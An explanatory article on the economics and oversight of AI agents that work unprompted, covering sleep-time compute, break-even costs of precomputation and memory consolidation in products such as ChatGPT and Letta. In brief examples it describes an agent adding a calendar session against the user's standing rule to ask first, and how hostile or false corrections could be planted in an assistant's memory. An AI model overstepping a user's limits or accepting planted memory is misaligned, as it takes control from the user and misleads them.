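# The economics and oversight of AI agents that work without being asked

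## What counts as work without a request

*Unrequested work* is computation or action by an AI system that no user message called for at that moment. Overnight, for example, a system may read a company's stored documents, rewrite its notes about a customer or check an inbox. Some systems then send the first message or change something on their own. Such work raises an economic problem, because somebody pays for each run whether or not anyone uses the result, and an oversight problem, because a reviewer has no request to compare the result with.

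### How a request bounds the work

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. It processes text in small pieces called *tokens*, often a word or part of one, and the companies that run models use tokens to measure input and output and to set prices. Customers on metered pricing pay per token, while those on a *flat-rate plan* pay a fixed monthly subscription. A model's *context* is the material available for it to work from, such as a question, a contract, a codebase or past conversations.

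A language model alone only produces text. To do anything else, it needs *tools*, which are programs it can call, such as a search engine, a calendar or a mail client. An *agent* is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a call, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next step, until it gives a final answer or reaches some limit.

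A user's message normally starts that loop, limits it by stating what the user wants, and sets its stopping point, which is when the user has an answer. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard cycle in which the agent receives a task, reasons, calls tools, answers or acts, and then resets, discarding what it learned. The paper notes that this is convenient for safety, because the agent is behaving well if the current prompt is clean and the user has authorised the current tool calls, and nobody needs to know its past. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) considers the same cycle wasteful because the agent sits idle between tasks.

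An agent that works during that dormant time must store its results somewhere, or the reset erases them. Ding and colleagues therefore define an always-on agent by what it retains, not by whether it runs continuously. A coding assistant that retains a repository's conventions for weeks qualifies even if it is idle for most of that time.

Unrequested work comes in several forms, and one product may combine them. *Sleep-time compute* is reasoning about a stored context before anyone asks a question about it. *Memory consolidation* is a background run that merges, corrects and rewrites what a system has stored about a user or task. A *standing monitor* is an agent that someone sets up once to watch a source and respond when it changes. A *proactive assistant* is a personal or office agent that looks for ways to help and starts the exchange itself.

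### What starts a run

Suppose an office manager's firm leases its printers under a contract that renews on 1 June unless she gives a month's notice. Her calendar has a reminder for late April. At two in the morning on 17 March, while she is asleep, the vendor emails to say that the renewal date is now 1 May. If that is right, her deadline for giving notice has moved from 1 May to 1 April, two weeks away. Her AI assistant has access to her email, her calendar and the firm's contracts.

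A *trigger* is whatever starts a run, and four different triggers could bring the assistant to this email:

- A user's message: at nine the manager asks what came in overnight.
- A schedule: every morning at six the assistant summarises new mail.
- An outside event: the email's arrival itself starts a run.
- The agent's own review: the assistant periodically goes over open matters, and on one such pass it compares the email with the calendar and the contract.

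Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, recognise three triggers for proactive work: an ongoing user request, an external event and an autonomous review. A user request is included because an agent can do unrequested work while carrying it out. In their example, a user asks an agent to fix a parsing error, and while fixing it the agent finds and repairs a separate defect in the same pipeline. The user never asked for the second repair, even though their message started the run. Knowing the trigger is therefore not enough to tell whether work is unrequested; each piece of work has to be compared with what the user wrote.

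Their other cases are closer to the office manager's. In one, a calendar notice shows a research meeting in ten minutes, and the agent fetches the notes from the previous meeting and offers a recap to the user, who is busy debugging. In another, the agent reviews an unfinished paper while its user is writing code, finds that the paper needs a human evaluation, and waits until night to prepare it. Oh and colleagues use "sleep time" for any inactive period between active phases of the user's workflow, including literal sleep, when background computation does not compete with the user's own tasks.

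Their list omits schedules, and one of their test scenarios shows why schedules are hard to classify. On a Monday evening, a shopper asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The shop's stock can only be checked after nine the next morning, so the agent is expected to schedule its own return visit. The Tuesday run starts at a set time, but the agent chose that time, which is very different from a user asking for a summary at six each day.

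### Long tasks and scheduled tasks

An agent that spends nine hours rewriting a program because a developer told it to is doing requested work, even if the developer slept the whole time. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) distinguish autonomy, the ability to act without supervision, from proactivity, which is deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. The nine-hour job needs a great deal of autonomy and almost no proactivity. The reverse is true of an agent that sends one unprompted line of advice and takes no other action.

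The trouble is that a long job contains hundreds of choices the user never mentioned. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, offer a test for telling which of them count. An intervention is proactive, on their definition, if

1. the system itself introduces something that the instruction does not entail, such as a new subgoal, a time to act, a search for information or an outside commitment;
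2. it could have stayed silent, or simply done the specified task, or taken some other course;
3. it selects the action from beliefs about the user's aim, the environment and the consequences; and
4. its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses or shares.

Choosing the wording, search path or implementation details of a requested task does not count as work without a request. In the nine-hour job, the order in which the agent rewrites the files is part of the request, but a complaint it files with another team about their library probably is not. The classification depends on what the instruction entails, and instructions are often vague. For example, an instruction to make the tests pass may or may not cover changing the tests.

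Scheduled tasks fall between requested and unrequested work. Tang and colleagues exclude them from proactivity because, although a timer starts the task without a new prompt, the user has already set when that happens and the system decides nothing. Bui and Evangelopoulos put them at the middle of three levels. At the lowest level, "reactive", agents run only when prompted. At the second, "scheduled", a clock or a predefined event starts the run, and the agent may filter or rank what it finds, but it does not learn when a particular developer would rather be left alone. At the top level, "situation-aware", an agent must watch continuously, weigh the benefit of speaking against the disruption of interrupting, treat silence as a choice and adjust to feedback. They placed four of the five deployed coding agents they compared at the middle level and none at the top.

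By either account the six o'clock mail summary is not proactive, but it is still unrequested work because nobody asked for it that morning. It uses tokens whether or not the manager reads it, and when she set it up she could not have known that it would one day contain a changed renewal date. She asked for this kind of run once, in advance, by giving a *standing instruction*, which is a general permission or goal under which an agent later acts without a new request. Standing instructions vary in how much they leave the agent to decide, from very little ("summarise new mail at six") to nearly everything ("keep the vendor contracts in order").

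A clock can also start a run in which the model decides almost everything. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents an older design in which the software woke the agent every half hour by default and sent the model a fixed prompt to read a checklist file, follow it strictly, and reply with a set acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The software then dropped the acknowledgement, so the user saw nothing. If the checklist was empty, the software skipped the run to save the cost of a model call, but if the file did not exist, the run went ahead and the model decided what to do. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a newer design that makes these wake-ups ordinary scheduled jobs and gives a new installation a half-hourly "Proactive check" that waits for the agent to be idle.

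Hu and colleagues say OpenClaw's initiative comes largely from schedules and routines that users specify, rather than from anticipating needs users have not stated. That is a fair description of when OpenClaw acts, but it fits what OpenClaw does less well, because the sample checklist includes the item "anything urgent in inboxes?" and the model has to judge what is urgent.

### How far the agent goes

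*Intervention depth* is how far an agent goes, unasked, in acting on what it finds once a run has started. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels: *prepare*, in which the agent gathers or organises material without presenting it or applying any change; *suggest*, in which it presents something for review; and *execute*, in which it acts without further confirmation. Here is the printer contract at each level.

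| Depth | What the assistant does overnight | What the manager finds in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Opens the contract, finds the notice clause, works out the 1 April deadline and saves a private note | Nothing, until she asks about the printers; then the answer is ready |
| Suggest | Does the same and writes her a message | A message with the new dates, the clause and an offer to move her reminder; her calendar is unchanged |
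| Execute | Does the same and moves the reminder to late March | A changed calendar and a report of the change |

The actions in the bottom row vary widely in their consequences. The manager can undo a moved reminder in seconds. A reply to the vendor accepting 1 May might bind her firm, and a notice of termination certainly could. The contract may not allow the vendor to change the date by email. In that case the right response is to object, and an assistant that changed the calendar without telling her would have mistaken the vendor's proposal for an agreed change.

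A *false alarm* is an interruption or action that the user did not need or want. Suppose the manager had already settled the new date by telephone and put it in her diary. The morning message would then be a false alarm. The private note would also waste tokens, but it would not be a false alarm because it interrupts nobody.

Other classifications divide the range slightly differently. Tang et al. include staying silent and asking questions alongside assisting and acting. Oh et al. assign clarifying questions about ambiguous requests to a separate field of research.

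The right depth varies between people, and between tasks for the same person. In the shopping scenario, Oh and colleagues wrote three versions of the customer, all of whom let the agent read records and keep private notes. The "Reviewer" wants to approve even saving a plan to a connected collection. The "Planner" lets the agent save the plan but must approve any purchase. The "Operator" lets the agent make the specified £160 purchase unaided but must separately approve a refund claim. A developer may let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing every change to the application. An agent can therefore do correct work at the wrong depth. In another of their scenarios, a language student has told the agent always to ask before adding a review session, but the agent adds a sensible one in a free slot and reports it afterwards.

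### From idle processors to consumer assistants

The idea of using a computer's idle time is older than language models. Horvitz (1997), in *Models of Continual Computation*, observed that researchers treated problem solving as starting when a problem arrives and ending with its solution, and asked what a machine should do between problems. *Thinking Ahead* (1999) took into account that a precomputed result can be refined further after the problem arrives. Horvitz (2001) gave the fullest account in *Principles and applications of continual computation*. He proved that, to minimize the expected wait, a machine should spend all its idle time on the most likely next problem until it has solved it, then move to the next most likely, regardless of how long each takes. The expected wait is the sum, over the possible problems, of each one's probability times the computing time it still needs. A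 second of advance work therefore saves 0.4 seconds on average if the problem has a probability of 0.4, but only 0.1 seconds if the probability is 0.1. If delay does more harm for some problems than for others, and the harm grows steadily with time, the machine multiplies each probability by the rate at which that problem's harm grows. Horvitz tried the approach on web pages, which then loaded slowly over modems. He used 95,000 moves between pages on the MSNBC news site to build a model of what readers open next. On 6,000 further moves, he found that fetching about fifteen pages ahead gave an even chance of already having the right one. All of this work is limited to preparation, so a wrongly fetched page wastes bandwidth but bothers nobody. In the same years, Horvitz also studied when software should interrupt a person.

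Letta's *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) introduced the term "sleep-time compute" in April 2025, along with experiments on mathematics problems. Letta, which makes software for agents with memory, argued that a model that resets between conversations cannot benefit from idle time, while an agent with stored context can turn "raw context" into "learned context" before anyone asks. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw that November, and the project took its present name in January 2026. Large companies followed that autumn. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, reported the launch of OpenAI's assistant on 29 September as a rival to Meta's Muse, and by mid-October Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, was also following Instinct and a test version of Google's Gemini Spark. He thinks an assistant that starts the exchange helps people who do not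 know where to begin because they can ask for anything. OpenAI at first limited dots to Pro subscribers; its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needed a lot of computing power. The company extended dots to the Plus plan on 2 December. In one use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the price of a television drops by $300 after the user buys it. The assistant checks the shop's price-match policy unasked, but starts the refund request only after the user approves.

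## Reasoning about stored material before a question arrives

When the office manager's assistant reads the printer contract on a quiet night and saves a note, it is only preparing. Preparation is the easiest unrequested work to measure, because an experimenter can count the tokens a model uses before and after the question arrives and can check the answer.

### Splitting one computation into two

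A reasoning model usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and on hard problems it tends to do better when it writes more of them. Kevin Lin, Charlie Snell and colleagues, who ran Letta's 2025 study, write this ordinary method as

T_B(q, c) → a

where q is the question, c is the context, a is the answer, T is the method of reasoning and B is the budget, roughly the number of tokens the model may spend. If five people ask about the same contract, the model spends B five times, and much of that work is the same each time.

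Sleep-time compute moves the shared part forward. While no question is waiting, the model runs

S(c) → c′

and when a question comes, it runs

T_b(q, c′) → a

with a budget b much smaller than B. The new context c′ is ordinary text, a note that restates the material together with whatever the model has inferred from it. Nothing inside the model changes, so the note is the only thing that carries over.

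In the idle phase, the model has one tool to rewrite its current note, which it can use up to ten times, and another to end the session. The researchers instruct it to draw every logical conclusion and plausible hypothesis it can from the material. For competition problems, they add that it is seeing only part of a problem and should predict how the rest might go and compute results likely to help. At answer time, the low-effort instructions are to take results from the note without working them out again.

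One of the study's problems comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Alice and Bob take turns removing either one or four counters from a stack of n. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The model receives these rules while idle and is asked only later how many values of n up to 2024 let Bob force a win.

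A good idle run can still do most of the reasoning before the question arrives. A player who faces one counter takes it and wins, while a player who faces two must leave one and loses. Three is a win because the player can leave two, and four is a win because the player can take them all. Five is a loss because the player must leave either four or one. Continuing shows that the pattern repeats every five counters, so the player to move loses exactly when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5. Once that rule is in the note, answering the question only requires counting the losing values of n. Up to 2024 there are 404 multiples of five and 405 numbers with remainder 2, so the answer is 809. The same note would also show who wins with 100 counters, but it would be little help with a question about how long the game lasts.

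### What the 2025 experiments found

Letta's researchers made their test problems by splitting existing ones in two, usually with the last sentence as the question and everything before it as the context. They gave 7,500 school-level word problems to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and 60 AIME problems to o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

With a note written in the idle phase, the models reached the same accuracy using about a fifth as many answer-time tokens, not counting the tokens spent while idle. More idle work raised accuracy further at a similar answer-time budget. The gain was up to 13% on the school problems, when the model wrote several notes in parallel and then read them all, and up to 18% on the AIME problems, when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of o1 and o3-mini in the idle phase.

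The method also failed in several cases. The notes helped o1 very little. On the school problems, the GPT-4o models with a large answer-time budget did slightly better without a note. The researchers suggest this may be because a note written to serve any question contains distractions from the one actually asked. The instructions may also have contributed, since at the highest effort setting they require the model to recompute any number it takes from the note, which loses much of the saving. Five parallel notes generally worked better than ten, so extra preparation can make results worse as well as more expensive.

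The advantage of having a note grew across five groups of school problems, sorted from the least predictable questions to the most. To sort them, the researchers used an older model, Llama 2 70B, to estimate how likely each question was given its context. In one predictable problem, Yusuf harvests a field of known yield once a year, and the question is how many grapes he gets in two years. In an unpredictable one, Isabella and Pavel have 199 minutes to walk to a shop, and the question adds that they have already wasted 48 of them on coffee, which could not have been predicted during an idle run. However, the predictable questions were also far simpler, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of predictability from that of ease.

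Exam problems probably make the method look better than it is, because they contain few facts that the question does not need. Snell's doctoral thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), gives the example of a juggler with 800 balls. A quarter are tennis balls, half of the tennis balls are indigo, and a tenth of those are marked. The number of marked indigo tennis balls, ten, is almost the only thing left to work out, and it is the answer to the question. As a check, the researchers had models guess both the question and its answer from the context alone. This did much worse than using the notes, so most questions were not obvious from the context. Still, a forty-page lease allows far more questions than a short exam problem.

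In a smaller test on real software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to add 33 features to two open-source projects after studying related changes and the code in advance. With small token budgets, preparation cut the tokens used at answer time by a factor of up to about 1.5. With large budgets, the unprepared agent did better because the prepared agent tended to edit more files. The score was a weak measure because it compared which files the agent and the developers had modified, not whether the code worked. The set-up was also somewhat artificial because the agent studied material that a real assistant would not have had. Before attempting change number 931 in one project, for example, it studied change number 5293, which developers proposed much later. The comparison is still fair, since both versions of the agent had this material.

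In the last experiment, which examined cost, the researchers had o3-mini write about ten further questions for each school problem. In one problem, Sofia gathers 33 blocks, 5 stuffed animals, twice as many action figures as blocks and stuffed animals combined, 12 crayons, 9 pages of 13 stickers, 28 stacking rings and enough bouncy balls to bring the total to 320 items for her brother. A single idle run can work out that there are 76 action figures, 117 stickers and 49 bouncy balls, each of which answers a different question. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by up to 2.5 times. With only one or two, preparation looked much less worthwhile.

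### When preparation pays for itself

The 2.5-fold saving depends on an assumption by Letta's researchers that a token costs ten times as much at answer time as in the idle phase, because hardware set up for fast responses is more expensive to run. Providers' actual off-peak prices may give a different ratio, so it is useful to leave the ratio open and call it t.

Let s be the number of tokens spent on idle reasoning and N the number of questions that follow. Counting every cost in idle tokens, N questions without preparation cost N·t·B. With preparation they cost s + N·t·b. Preparation is therefore cheaper when

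N > s / (t(B − b))

Suppose the idle run takes 20,000 tokens and cuts each answer from 2,000 tokens to 400, the five-fold reduction in the experiments. Each question then saves 1,600 answer-time tokens. At t = 10, where idle tokens cost a tenth as much as answer-time tokens, the break-even point is 1.25 questions, so the run saves money from the second question on. At t = 1, where both cost the same, the break-even point is 12.5 questions.

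This assumes that somebody asks. If p is the probability that any question comes at all, and N is now the average number when at least one does, the expected number is pN, and the condition becomes

N > s / (p·t(B − b))

Suppose the office manager's firm holds 1,000 contracts, and staff ask about only 100 of them. Reading all of them in advance takes 20 million tokens, and the savings on each consulted contract must also offset the tokens spent on nine that staff never open. The break-even point rises tenfold, to 12.5 questions per consulted contract at t = 10 and 125 at t = 1.

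The calculation also has to allow for questions the note does not cover, where it saves nothing. The note may make the context longer, and the model has to read that context for every question. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) analyses the trade-off between extra reading and saved writing in terms of time. A model reads its input much faster than it writes, so added context is worthwhile as long as reading it takes less time than the writing it saves. The table changes one assumption at a time, and all its figures are illustrative.

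| Assumption | Break-even at t = 10 | Break-even at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody certainly asks, and the note always helps | 1.25 questions | 12.5 questions |
| The note helps with half the questions | 2.5 | 25 |
| The note adds 4,000 tokens of reading per question, at a fifth of the price of writing | 2.5 | 25 |
| Staff ask about one contract in ten | 12.5 per consulted contract | 125 per consulted contract |

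The choice of model also affects the break-even point. Letta recommends a stronger model for the idle phase, since nobody is waiting for it, and in 2025 gave the example of GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet preparing notes for GPT-4o-mini. If the idle model costs five times as much per token, a t of 10 falls to 2, and the break-even point in the simplest case rises from 1.25 questions to 6.25. Better notes might offset this by lowering b.

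A user may also be willing to lose money on preparation to get answers faster. Someone on the phone to the vendor may happily pay for 20,000 idle tokens to get the notice date a minute sooner. The formula includes the value of speed only to the extent that the price of answer-time tokens reflects it.

### Choosing what to prepare

An idle run can do only so much, and the savings depend on what it works on. Horvitz's theory of continual computation is about this choice. His rule of finishing the likeliest problem first applies when a half-finished solution is worthless. Many results improve gradually, however, and for those he defined the *expected value of precomputation*. In simplified notation it is

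EVP = Σ pᵢ · Vᵢ(tᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that problem i comes next and Vᵢ(tᵢ) is the benefit of having already spent time tᵢ on it. If each problem brings diminishing returns, the machine should always work on whichever one currently adds the most expected value per second. Suppose a question about renewal dates has a probability of 0.5 and one about late fees 0.3. If another second on dates would add one unit of value and a first second on fees would add four, the expected gains are 0.5 and 1.2, and the machine should move on to fees even though its work on dates is unfinished.

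Horvitz added that switching between problems involves overhead, so it makes sense only if enough idle time is likely to remain. He recommended that the machine favour results with the highest expected value per unit of memory when storage is short, and that it reserve some probability for unforeseen problems, which it cannot prepare for.

One of his applications was a diagnostic program that recommends tests. While the user carries out a test, the program is idle and can prepare its next recommendation. To do this, it can use the probabilities of the possible results, which it already estimated when choosing the test. An assistant reading a contract has no similar list of likely questions.

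A more basic difference is that idle time is free in Horvitz's simplest cases, so doing something useful is always better than doing nothing. A customer who pays by the token pays for any work done in idle time, and for many documents it is best to do no preparation.

When the question is hard to guess, a general note may be better than a specific one. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, gives a small example with invented timings. Four blocks of text arrive one second apart, and an answer is due half a second after the stream ends. Tallying the facts for a known question takes a quarter of a second per block, while building an index that serves every question takes three quarters. If the question comes only at the end, the options are:

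- Wait for the question, then tally. This takes 1.25 seconds of processing, and the answer is 0.75 seconds late.
- Build the general index. This takes 3.25 seconds, and the answer is always on time.
- Guess the question and tally for it. A correct guess takes 1.75 seconds and just meets the deadline, while a wrong one takes 2.75 and misses it by a second.

If the guess is right 60% of the time, the index is clearly more reliable. But if the time limit is 2.75 seconds, the index takes too long and guessing is the best of the three options.

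Zhang also recommends separating prepared material into three kinds: what the evidence supports, what would be useful for many questions, and what depends on a guess. The prompt in the 2025 study instead has the model put conclusions and hypotheses in one note and, when uncertain, write down the most likely new facts. A person or model reading the note later may be unable to tell which parts were guesses.

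Later systems have tried to reduce the guessing. *Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference* (2026) describes a nightly job for business data that reruns the previous day's 50 most common queries on fresh figures. The system in *Attention Once Is All You Need* (2026) re-evaluates a list of registered questions whenever the processor is idle between arrivals of new data. A registered question is close to a standing instruction and removes most of the uncertainty about what to prepare. *Panini* (2026) is nearer to the general index. It stores each text as a network of linked questions and answers, which it can later follow without calling the model repeatedly. It had the best average result on six question-answering benchmarks and gave the model 2 to 30 times less context than competing methods did.

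### When the material changes

A note written in February would say that the printer contract renews on 1 June, which may be wrong after the vendor's email in March. The N in the break-even formula therefore counts only the questions that arrive before the material next changes. If a document changes every month and the break-even point is 12.5, notes on it save money only if at least 13 questions arrive each month, unless updating the notes costs less than rewriting them.

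Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, measured how much less computation it can take to update prepared memory than to rebuild it. The memory was the internal state of a model, Llama 3.1 8B, after reading a text, rather than a written note. This state was either saved directly or compressed by further training. Training the compressed version only on new material cut the computation for each update by a factor of fifteen, but after thirteen updates the memory was no better than one that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the older training data kept the quality up and took about half the computation of starting again.

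The easiest way to update an old memory is to leave it unchanged and put a correction next to it. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used a single correction only about a third of the time, and this fell below a tenth with 512 accumulated revisions. Wording made a large difference. The model followed over nine-tenths of the corrections that named the question they answered, but only a tenth of those that gave just a labelled value. For the printers, "renewal date: 1 May" would probably work less well than a sentence beginning "If anyone asks when the printer contract renews". Shepard also found that false values worked nearly as well as true ones when the correction named the question, so a vendor who knew this could word an email that way to get a false value accepted. These results come mainly from one small model, and stronger ones may handle corrections better.

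### Tests on newer models

None of these follow-ups repeats the split maths problems on a leading 2026 model. Snell's thesis, from May 2026, reports the original experiments with the original models. The closest to a replication is *IdleSpec* (2026), which adapts sleep-time compute to a different kind of idle time, the seconds or minutes an agent spends waiting for a tool such as a web search. The paper compares this adapted version with its own new method on two sets of research tasks. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

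| Model | No idle work | Sleep-time compute | IdleSpec's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.9 | 31.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.2 | 29.4 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5 | 50.1 | 55.6 |

Sleep-time compute did not help two of the models and made the third worse. *IdleSpec* attributes this to the model inventing material while it waits and then being misled by it. In the paper's own method, the model drafts alternative plans, some for a successful tool call and some for a failed one. The agent can use or ignore these plans once it has the result.

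The token counts for sleep-time compute are just as discouraging. On the middle level of one task set, Qwen3.5-4B used 7,126 tokens without idle work. With sleep-time compute, it used 3,393 tokens while waiting and 7,048 afterwards, a saving of only 78, and its accuracy fell from 26.4% to 21.3%. Even at t = 10, each run's notes would have to be used more than four times to break even, but each run served only one task. The paper's own method used 5,284 idle tokens and saved 1,160, enough to break even after one use at t = 10 but not at t = 1. It also raised accuracy to 31.8%.

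This test was somewhat unfair to the original claim, because an agent waiting for a search result lacks the information it needs, whereas a model with a stored contract has the whole text. The researchers were also testing a rival to their own method. Sleep-time compute still matched the new method on one measure. In 22 machine-learning contests, it raised the share of entries that beat the median human score from 40.1% to 59.1%. The evidence so far supports large savings when the stored material is complete and the questions follow closely from it, but neither condition held while these agents waited for their tools.

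### Moving the preparation inside the model

A written note has to go back through the model with every question. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, tried storing the result of idle work in the model itself. A language model normally keeps an internal record of every token in its context, and this record grows with the text. Some newer designs add *fast weights*, a grid of numbers of fixed size that the model updates as it reads. In simplified form the update is

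new memory = α × old memory + β × new association

where α controls how much of the old memory survives and β how strongly the new item enters it. These weights change with each text and are separate from the permanent ones that the model learns in training.

Such a model usually reads a passage once. Lee and colleagues trained theirs to stop when the context was full, reread it several more times while updating the fast weights, and then delete the detailed record. The model had to answer later questions from the fast weights in a single step, with no written reasoning. The extra passes helped most on problems that needed many steps. On word problems padded with irrelevant text, making four passes instead of one raised the score of Ouro, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, from 41.9% to 61.5% on six-step problems and from 21.0% to 27.2% on eight-step problems.

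In that test, however, the model had the question before it read the text, so the result is little evidence about preparing for unknown questions. In a more artificial test, the model read a shuffled chain of links, lost access to it, and only then received the question's starting point and the number of links it involved. Within the training budget, only the four-pass version began to make progress on questions sixteen links long. Training also took more computation, roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

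Any business with access to a model can ask it to write notes, but fast weights need a model that its developer has built and trained for the purpose. Notes are also easier to review. The office manager could open a note, find the wrong renewal date and correct it, but she couldn't interpret the grid of numbers that fast weights store.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) objects that Letta's method works on the context and leaves the model untrained, and proposes regular sleep phases in which the model consolidates what it has learned. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the repeated passes to the more common transformer design, in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The model keeps its detailed record of the context, and the extra passes refine that record. On unfamiliar code, a model with two passes predicted the next token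 as well as an ordinary model with 2.1 times as much context, and with four passes the ratio was 2.39. Generation, including the extra passes, took less than 3% longer with two passes and 8% longer with four. Near the start of a text, before the first pause, these models did worse than the ordinary one, so short documents would not benefit.

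## Rewriting memory between conversations

Memory consolidation uses idle time between conversations to rewrite the record an assistant keeps of its user and its past work. Assistants usually add to this record piece by piece during conversations, and over many sessions it fills up with duplicates, contradictions and expired facts. The office manager could check a note about the printer contract against the contract itself, but the only source for a note about her own plans may be something she mentioned in passing months ago.

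### How a run works

Letta released background memory agents in April 2025, based on its research on sleep-time compute. The software creates two agents for each assistant. The main agent talks to the user, calls tools, and can search the conversation history and an archive of saved items. It also has a *core memory*, a few blocks of text that are always in its context, but it can't edit them. The background agent edits both the main agent's core memory and its own. In MemGPT, Letta's earlier design, a single agent did everything, which could slow its replies and, Letta thought, make it less reliable.

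Developers choose how often Letta's background agent runs. More frequent runs use more tokens but allow more revision. Other systems wait until there is enough new material. *Claude Code /dream* (2026), a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's coding agent, describes a run that starts automatically after 24 hours and five sessions, although most users did not yet have it in March. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a service for developers who build agents on its Claude models. The developer's software requests each run, or "dream", which reads one existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. The transcripts let the model check an entry against the original conversation and find things that earlier notes missed.

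The model edits memory through three operations, which *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls write, revise and prune. It writes an entry when it finds something new and useful, revises one to correct it or merge it with another, and prunes one that has become invalid or redundant.

Suppose the manager's store contains "printer contract renews 1 June", "printer lease renewal: 1 June" and "give notice on printers by 1 May". A run would merge the first two entries, then have to decide how to handle the vendor's email, which gives the renewal date as 1 May. Anthropic's dreams replace a contradicted entry with the latest value. That rule is sensible for a changed address, but here it could record the vendor's proposal as an agreed date, and hostile text could enter the store the same way. If the change were genuine, the model would also have to move the notice deadline to 1 April,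 even though the email doesn't mention that deadline.

Letta's background agent edits the core memory in place, and the main agent can read it at any time, even if the revision is unfinished. Anthropic's service leaves the original memory store unchanged and builds a new one, which takes minutes to a few hours. The developer can inspect the new store, then attach it to later sessions or discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) also describes an option to update memory automatically, without a review.

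Letta's main agent starts the next conversation with its whole core memory available, but it has to search the archive. A mistake in core memory can therefore affect any answer, while a mistake in the archive does harm only when a search finds it.

### ChatGPT's "dreaming"

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, was a list that the model added to during conversations, mostly when the user told it to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process, "dreaming", which drew on past chats to supplement the list. On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a version that can replace the list, starting with paying users in the United States.

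OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes tests of three abilities: carrying facts forward, following preferences and keeping up with the passage of time. In its example of carrying facts forward, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". The model does well if it recalls the user's camera equipment and recommends something compatible.

OpenAI presented the results as charts. *ChatGPT 'Dreaming V3' Memory* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, gives figures that secondary coverage read off those charts. Factual recall was 41.5% for the 2024 system, 67.9% for the 2025 system and 82.8% for the new one. The new system also scored 71.3% on preferences and 75.1% on time-dependent questions. Even on OpenAI's own test, it failed about one in six factual prompts and one in four time-dependent prompts.

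The recall score covers everything from storing a fact to using it in an answer. It does not show how much of the memory is false, because a false entry lowers the score only if a test prompt involves it. OpenAI did not release the test prompts. In the announcement, OpenAI also did not say whether the same model answered for all three systems, so better models may account for part of the rise.

OpenAI cut the computation needed to provide dreaming to free users to about a fifth of what it had been, which made it practical to offer it to them. The figure does not cover the rest of ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave no cost per user. OpenAI also doubled the memory capacity of the Plus and Pro plans.

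### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic offers consolidation to developers but has largely dropped it from its own chat app. It announced the developer service, called dreams, on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), and the service was still a research preview in November. Anthropic reports that Harvey, a company using dreams for legal drafting, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests, as its agents remembered details such as workarounds for particular file types. For a rise that large, the agents must have completed at most about a sixth of their tasks before, so the result is weak evidence of how much dreams would help agents that already work well.

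Claude's chat app used to summarise a user's conversations every 24 hours. Anthropic announced a redesign on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude now saves short files on individual topics during the chat, so a new deadline mentioned in one conversation is already available in the next. A small number of business customers still have the daily summary. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that users lose the pause at the end of a conversation when they could decide it was not worth keeping.

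Google Cloud's *Generate memories* describes how Memory Bank, Google's product for developers, extracts information that matches a list of topics, then compares it with existing memories and updates or deletes them where necessary. It can do this in the background while the agent keeps working. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* explains that the Gemini app also remembers details from past chats by default, but that alone does not show that the app rewrites these memories between conversations.

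### Errors in a single rewrite

Yang and colleagues divide the errors into omission, corruption and hallucination, and give examples from two existing memory systems. In one example, the model dropped the dates of a split and a reunification. In another, it placed Voltaire in the 17th century, although the source text associated him with the 18th. In a third, it stored a statement about John W. Ingram that appeared in neither the source text nor the earlier memory.

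An update can also turn a guess into a fact less obviously. In OpenAI's example of good updating, ChatGPT has a note about the user's upcoming trip to Singapore and changes it to the past tense once the dates have passed. If the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the same update would record a trip that did not happen. But if ChatGPT left the note unchanged, it might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who is back in California.

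Memories can seem to conflict when they don't. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of two conflicting memories, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Both may be true of the same runner, and a model that kept only the later memory would lose the reason the injury matters.

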